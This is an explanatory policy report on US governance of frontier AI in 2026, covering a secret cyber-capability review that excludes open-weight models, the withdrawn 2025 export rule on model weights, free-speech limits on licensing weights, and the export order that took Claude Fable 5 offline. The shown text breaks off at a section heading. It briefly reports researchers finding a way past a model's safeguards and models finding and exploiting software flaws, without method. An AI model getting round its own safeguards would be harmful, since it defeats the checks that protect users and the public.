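In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set a capability threshold for AI models and keep the test for it secret. Two months later, officials told AI companies that the resulting review would cover only closed models. It does not cover equally capable models whose weights are published, whether the developer is in America or China.

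### What the order sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

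The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their own networks. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role.

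The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult CISA and several White House officials. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a month before public release. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community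 banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The threshold is therefore partly a way to choose which models defenders should get first.

Nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to have its model classified, refuse access to a covered model, or release it while tests are still running. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue under it if officials demanded approval anyway.

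The NSA is probably the agency best able to judge a hacking test, since breaking into computers is part of its job, but it is unclear how many people it can spare. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources are available for building the benchmark. Thirty days is also fairly tight. OpenAI took 25 days from its first public warning to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and it was testing its own model with its own staff.

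### What companies heard in August

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor reported that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from these conversations, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

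The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House withheld the framework anyway. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know the rules only from people who heard the briefing.

Those people told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A source familiar with the briefing said the same in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

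The briefing's definition differs from the order's, which covers a model based on its score on a cyber test. The briefing adds how the developer releases the model, how it compares with other models, and whether it is judged to pose a risk. Officials may use the classified score to settle the last two, but nobody has said so publicly. The two definitions could cover different models. When a competitor releases a better model, an older one can stop being state of the art even though it still exceeds a fixed score. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would score too low on the cyber test to be covered by the order, yet it might well count as a national security risk.

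The practical terms are a little clearer. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government is then more likely to test the version customers will use, but the developer has less time to fix a problem without delaying the launch. The model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan thinks those limits apply to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would also restrict internal use of unreleased models, which most rules don't cover.

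### Why open models are outside

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion came with the framework, whose definition of a covered model leaves out open models and so rules out a voluntary test before release. The framework also reportedly includes a clause saying that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released, but that clause alone would still allow such a test.

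The administration has apparently given no public reason for excluding open models. One explanation is that the framework depends on companies wanting to cooperate with Washington, and Chinese developers have little reason to. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese open models. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, surely wouldn't hand an unreleased model to the NSA. But this doesn't explain why American open models are excluded, because their developers could volunteer as easily as anyone else.

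Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to Axios that the administration fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. That would explain why it spared American open models too. Lobbying by Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, might also explain it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026, in the Daily Signal) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. The timing suggests lobbying, but it doesn't show what they discussed.

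Mitchell also reports that officials told the companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models. None appears to have followed by early December.

For Chinese models, the administration has considered other tools. In 2025 it discussed an order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations, and the NSA and the White House cyber office considered an advisory against using Chinese models. These measures would work by influencing American companies and users, and an attacker could ignore them. The government would still not learn what a Chinese model could do before its weights were public.

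Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, warned that excluding open models could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. The boost is probably small, because Chinese models would have avoided a voluntary American review anyway, and the American open models they compete with are excluded too. The review delays only closed American models whose developers agree to it.

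American open-weight developers don't agree on whether the exclusion helps them. Some people told Nolan that lighter treatment could benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Some companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they were allowed to submit a model. If they aren't, they can't use the framework to have the NSA check a model before publication.

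### Two equally capable models

Suppose two American companies each finish a model in the same week, and both models would score the same on the classified test, well above the threshold. One company plans to sell access through its own service, and the other plans to publish the weights.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |
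| Can be a covered frontier model | Yes | No |
| Government testing before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None under the framework |
| Early access for hospitals, banks and utilities | Possible | None under the framework |
| Options if someone finds a serious danger after release | Tighten filters, cut off users or withdraw the model | Stop distributing new copies |

The framework offers the early check to developers of closed models but not to developers of open ones. If the purpose is to find dangerous hacking ability before strangers can use it, a month of testing is more useful for an open model, because an open model can't be withdrawn after release.

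A threshold like this separates strong closed models from all other models. A bank's security team can learn nothing from it about an open model, which may not be covered because it is weak or because its developer published the weights.

The best defence of leaving out open models is what NTIA calls the "runway", the time before open models match the best closed ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. If open models stay that far behind, the government can use the time to warn companies and repair software, and testing an open model once it catches up might add little.

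But this defence holds only temporarily if the threshold is a fixed score. If officials set it at the level of the best closed model on 1 August 2026, an open model eight months behind would reach it around April 2027 and remain outside the framework. Defenders would have had eight valuable months to prepare, but many organisations take longer to replace vulnerable software. An open model could also combine familiar abilities in a way that no closed model had shown.

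The definition reported from the briefing also leaves unclear whether officials could review a model released in stages. If an American company launched a model as Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model would be closed at first and open soon afterwards.

In theory, a developer could also publish its weights to avoid the review. Few would do so for that reason alone, because they would give up much of the income from a closed model to escape a month of voluntary testing. The incentive would grow if the review became compulsory in practice.

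### One agency sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as letting the NSA director both choose the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president and may lack the technical staff to challenge the NSA's result.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks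 this is manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

This is a practical way to involve more qualified people. However, the assessors would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them. They would be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark, but would have more trouble resisting the department if it wanted a particular answer.

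The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. A utility or bank currently has no public standard to meet. Early access to a strong hacking model has both security and commercial value, so unexplained choices of partners invite suspicion even if they are sound.

### How much has to be secret

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

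In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that a secret evaluation fails at its main purpose of giving the public a reason to trust a model. Outside researchers can't check the evaluators' assumptions or even their competence. People may suspect favouritism if the government clears a model, or a grudge if it objects to one.

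There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A model trained on a published benchmark gets a score that overstates its ability, and this worry led OpenAI to write new tests for Astra. If the passing score were published, a developer that wanted to avoid the covered category could aim just below it. Londoño also accepts that some details could help attackers.

These arguments for secrecy apply to the questions, the answers and perhaps the exact score, but not to the meaning of "state-of-the-art", the procedure for submitting a model or the list of officials who take part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4, which relied partly on private benchmarks, shows that one can be kept secret without the other.

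The government could also publish how many attempts a model gets and how much computing power it may use per attempt, because those choices can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Outside experts could then criticise the method without seeing the test questions.

Defenders of withholding the framework have cited national security and said that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because officials could publish each version with a date. A company that missed the briefing has to guess whether its next model might be covered. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

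### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release, as Forlini reports. No rule required either company to cooperate, but both had just seen the government act against a competitor.

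The Cato Institute calls this kind of pressure "jawboning", meaning that officials get a company to agree to something by hinting at what will happen if it refuses. As an example, it reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the leaders of Trump's AI task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, described the arrangement to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime".

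The administration can point out that the order expressly rules out licensing, but that sentence limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, not their powers under other laws, including export controls. A better answer is that companies have their own reasons to take part, such as free expert testing and a chance to warn infrastructure operators before a launch. No company is publicly known to have suffered for refusing a review under the framework, so the evidence of coercion is mainly the June action and Michael's remark, though those would be enough to make a careful company lawyer recommend cooperation.

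Officials who lack the legal power to demand access can still get it through informal pressure, at least from an American company that has a lot to lose. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because a company can't know what it must do to satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also objects to the setting. She sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still need the NSA's help with the hardest cyber tests, but it could publish its rules and answer to Congress publicly.

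### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a safety pledge that has been reported under two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (The Tribune) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both articles describe the same signatories, date and four commitments, so this is almost certainly one document.

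In the Accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check those controls, to hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge. The Accord is broader than the framework because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, with no reported exception for open ones.

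The Accord adds very little to what the government can do. It sets no threshold and gives officials no access to models, and the companies choose and pay the auditors, who report to the board committee. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, Folha de Pernambuco reports.

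The pledge may give the government one indirect power. Another Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks a public promise. But the FTC could judge whether the company had kept its promise without knowing whether the model was above any capability threshold.

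On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, says it will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Better incident reports would help officials, who now learn of some escapes by reading company blogs. Kupor's office could help too, because Executive Order 14409 told it to expand the recruitment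 of cybersecurity specialists. But the Force's announced duties don't include testing models, and Trump announced no new money or legal powers for the agencies that test them.

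## The 2025 export rule on model weights and its exemption for open ones

In January 2025, the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, but let anyone publish the weights of a model of any size without one. The White House made a similar choice nineteen months later, when it left open models out of its testing framework. Unlike the framework, the export rule was binding, but companies never had to comply with it because the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before the deadline.

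### How export law reaches a file of numbers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Exporters check the Bureau's list of controlled items to find out whether they need a licence for a given country. "Technology" on this list means information needed to develop, produce or use something, and the Bureau classified model weights as technology.

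If a company in San Francisco gives a Brazilian employee there access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, called a deemed export, even though the technology never leaves the country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American business.

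The regulations generally don't cover anything already "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. So a developer could need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them online for anyone to download.

Regulators can make exceptions to this exclusion. In 2020 the Commerce Department decided that certain files for 3D-printing guns would remain controlled even after someone posted them online. A future administration could try the same with model weights.

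### What category 4E091 controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, mostly concerned chips. It also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It saw no point in a lower threshold because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers had similar models.

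A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and for most countries the Bureau would refuse by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security requirements. They could also keep weights in many other countries, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Their employees didn't need deemed-export licences, so a Chinese researcher could keep working at an American laboratory.

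The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. It put no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through the developer's service.

Developers counted operations with the standard formula for training compute, but the rule added a provision on distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, unless the other model's weights were public, the operations used to train that model.

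Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 to train. The total is at least 1.7 × 10^26, so the small model needs a licence. If the answers had come from an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, R1's own training wouldn't have counted. The distinction is sensible because anybody can already distil an open model.

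### Why the Bureau exempted open weights

The exemption for published weights had no upper limit. It also covered modified versions of open models, unless the modification took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a separate, movable threshold, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which conflicts with the regulation itself.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the economic and social benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation tools with them. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models for dangers. The Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker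 than the best closed ones.

Those last two reasons depended on the state of the field in January 2025. The Bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the exemption would not have expired if they had grown. If somebody had published the weights of a dangerous model trained with 10^27 operations, the rule would have allowed it.

The balance of benefits and risks also depends on who might misuse a model. Just Security points out that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones. An open model could therefore greatly help a criminal gang even if it adds little to China's abilities.

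Removing the exemption for open weights wouldn't have brought DeepSeek-V3 under 4E091, because its training compute was far below the threshold. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that export controls leave models such as V3 unrestricted, but it attributes this to enforcement becoming impractical after publication.

### A threshold that rises with the best open model

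The rule also exempted some closed models. In the introduction, the Bureau described these as models less powerful than the best published one. It reasoned that someone who can download a strong model has little reason to steal the weights of a weaker one.

The regulation applied this idea in three steps. Officials or exporters would first identify the most capable published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this threshold would need no licence under 4E091. To give exporters some certainty, the threshold would not fall when training methods improved.

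Suppose two American companies have closed models, A and B, that took 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Matching the best open model would take only 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the basic threshold of 10^26, so both companies need licences. Then a developer in China publishes a much stronger model, and matching that one would take 2 × 10^26:

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
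|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Licence required | No licence required |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | Licence required | Licence required |

The open release frees A even though A itself hasn't changed and American officials had no say in the release.

The example also shows that the regulation departs from the Bureau's reasoning by comparing operations rather than ability. Suppose A's developer has secret methods that make each operation twice as productive. A would then perform like a model trained with published methods on 3 × 10^26 operations. It would be stronger than the new open model and well worth stealing, but it would still need no licence. The Bureau knew that closed developers had such advantages, because it cited them as one reason open models were behind.

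The figure of 2 × 10^26 would be uncertain too. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put the correct figure between about 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26. At the low end A would still need a licence, and at the high end neither model would.

An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from the Bureau or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). It could also ask the Bureau for a decision. CAISI has since made part of the comparison the rule called for, judging the open model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Someone applying the rule would still have had to estimate how much compute it would take to match GLM-5.2 using published methods.

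A comparison of overall ability can also hide differences in the ability that worries officials most. Under the rule, an open model that was strong in mathematics but weak at hacking, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, could have led to an exemption for a closed model that was much better at hacking.

### Withdrawn but still on the books

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries it treated as second-tier. The bureau promised a replacement but gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

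The department had only started to rescind the rule. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, later confirmed that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and it was still there in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The GAO also found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as another law firm, Pillsbury, explains. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and the Bureau hadn't sent the order.

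Exporters still faced a published rule that officials had promised not to enforce. Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, said she would advise a client to comply with the published text, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Her caution is reasonable because the government has five years to bring an export case, and a later administration might decide to enforce the rule. The Bureau's public promise would give a company accused in such a case a strong defence.

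The uncertainty spread to older rules on chips. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau had to clarify that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for advanced chips, even for their offices in other countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's closed models, although it had dropped the rule on model weights.

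### An enforcement agency built for goods

The Bureau received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Both figures are far more than CAISI's $10 million, but the Bureau has to police exports of everything from aircraft parts to chipmaking machines. The 2027 request covers 1,077 positions, including 370 new enforcement posts and 40 new analysts for tariff investigations, so at most about 670 are existing positions.

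In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). Much of that workload involves chips. The Bureau has pursued attempts to divert servers containing advanced chips through third countries. Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the department issued a new rule in November to close another chip loophole.

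The Bureau's methods suit physical goods much better than weights. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. An officer who visits a data centre can count the servers to see whether any are missing, but finding a licensed copy of a model's weights doesn't prove that there is no second copy.

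The budget request includes 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the request doesn't mention the backlog of licence applications. Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. A developer that asked the Bureau to classify a new model might therefore wait a long time, and the Bureau would still depend on CAISI and the Energy Department for the technical answer.

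### Whether weights are speech

To close the open-weight exemption, the government would have to require developers to get permission before publishing weights. That raises a free-speech problem under the First Amendment, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest precedents are three appeals-court cases about computer code.

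In the first, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated publication as an export that needed a licence. In 1999 a three-judge panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little judicial protection. The court then withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

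*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The court held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government could still regulate what code does if it had a substantial interest and wasn't trying to suppress ideas.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that defeated DVD copy protection. The court accepted that the program was speech, but allowed the restriction because the law targeted what the program did.

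Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, but weights are produced by training, and nobody can read billions of them as an explanation of anything. On the other hand, researchers publish weights to share their results, and others learn by studying and modifying them. If courts treat weights as speech, the government's best argument would come from *Corley*, because a capability threshold targets what a model can do.

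However, *Corley* upheld an order that a judge had issued after a trial, whereas a licensing system would stop publication before any court had heard the case. Courts are most suspicious of this kind of restriction, called a prior restraint, because an official can silence someone by delaying a decision. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security.

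Regulators have an unusually good reason to want a prior restraint on weights, since nobody can recall them once they are published. But a court would probably ask for evidence of a serious and immediate threat, which is harder to provide than a claim that a model might be dangerous.

### What a lawful licensing system would need

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, and other cases require clear standards as well. Ordinary export licensing would do badly against them if the government extended it to the publication of weights:

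| Protection | Export licensing |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | The 10^26 threshold is fairly clear, but the comparison with open models is vague |
| A quick decision | Up to 90 days, with some delays not counted |
| Prompt review by a court | The export statute rules out most ordinary challenges, though constitutional claims remain possible |
| The government justifies a refusal | Under 4E091, officials presumed refusal for most countries |

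The government could reply that it doesn't need all of these protections, because in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Supreme Court didn't require the full *Freedman* procedure for a permit system that didn't depend on the content of speech. But that case was about events in a public park, and a refusal to license weights would block publication everywhere.

These protections would also demand a lot of regulators. Suppose a law gave officials two weeks to object to an open release and required them to prove the danger to a judge. They would need a convincing test result in that time, and the developer's lawyers could challenge any result that was as uncertain as AISI's 3 successes in 10. An understaffed agency would have to let most models through or refuse them on evidence that might not hold up in court.

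### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint would have to be something, most obviously advanced chips, that people still need after downloading a model and that only a few suppliers can provide.

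Chips only partly meet that test for running a published model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is compressed to half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A home computer can't hold that much, but a determined group could rent or smuggle that many chips. Chip controls may limit how many copies such a group can run, but they probably can't stop it from running one. A smaller distilled model would need far less hardware.

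Controls have a better chance of slowing the training of the next large model, which can take thousands of chips running for months. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American limits. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They could still delay a competitor, which would give defenders more time.

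Cloud computing is another possible point of control. A Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre hasn't imported any, so ordinary chip controls may not cover it. The weight rule helped to close this gap by presuming that certain cloud services for training large models would lead to an unlicensed export of the finished weights. According to the National Law Review, rescinding the rule appears to have reopened the gap. Even if the Bureau had enforced the rule, the presumption wouldn't have covered a training run as small as V3's.

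The Bureau can enforce controls on chips and cloud services without judging how capable a model is, because its staff can count chips and check who is buying or renting them. But because these controls don't measure capability, they can't separate a dangerous open model from a harmless one. They slow all the AI work of the companies they cover, including work on models that an open-source exemption would leave unrestricted.

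The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". This approach avoids having to classify models, and it works against a company that misuses a model and has assets to lose. It is much weaker against an anonymous attacker abroad, who may have done the damage before anyone opens a case.

Only the Chinese government can stop developers from publishing the weights of models made in China. Its commerce ministry has reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

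## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Thirteen months after dropping the Biden administration's rule on model weights, the Commerce Department used export law to take two closed Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline in one evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

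### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

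Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

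Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give access to either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national in the United States who wasn't a permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10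 p.m.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that such a control could keep researchers away from the model they need to fix.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide the next day.

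### Who assessed Amazon's report

Officials had about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and the 90-minute demand. An American official said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official didn't say which agency ran the tests, what they measured, or whether they came before the letter.

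Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. Transformer had found little sign that CAISI's evaluations influenced the decision. Both accounts could be right if CAISI tested the model but more senior officials decided on other grounds.

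The government may have had other grounds for the order. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the China explanation for the order depends on anonymous sources.

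Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

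Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company, and the government hasn't published results that outsiders could compare.

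Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for those results on 18 June. They also asked who had done the evaluations, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to show to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). The department appears not to have published a reply.

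### A licence requirement for one company

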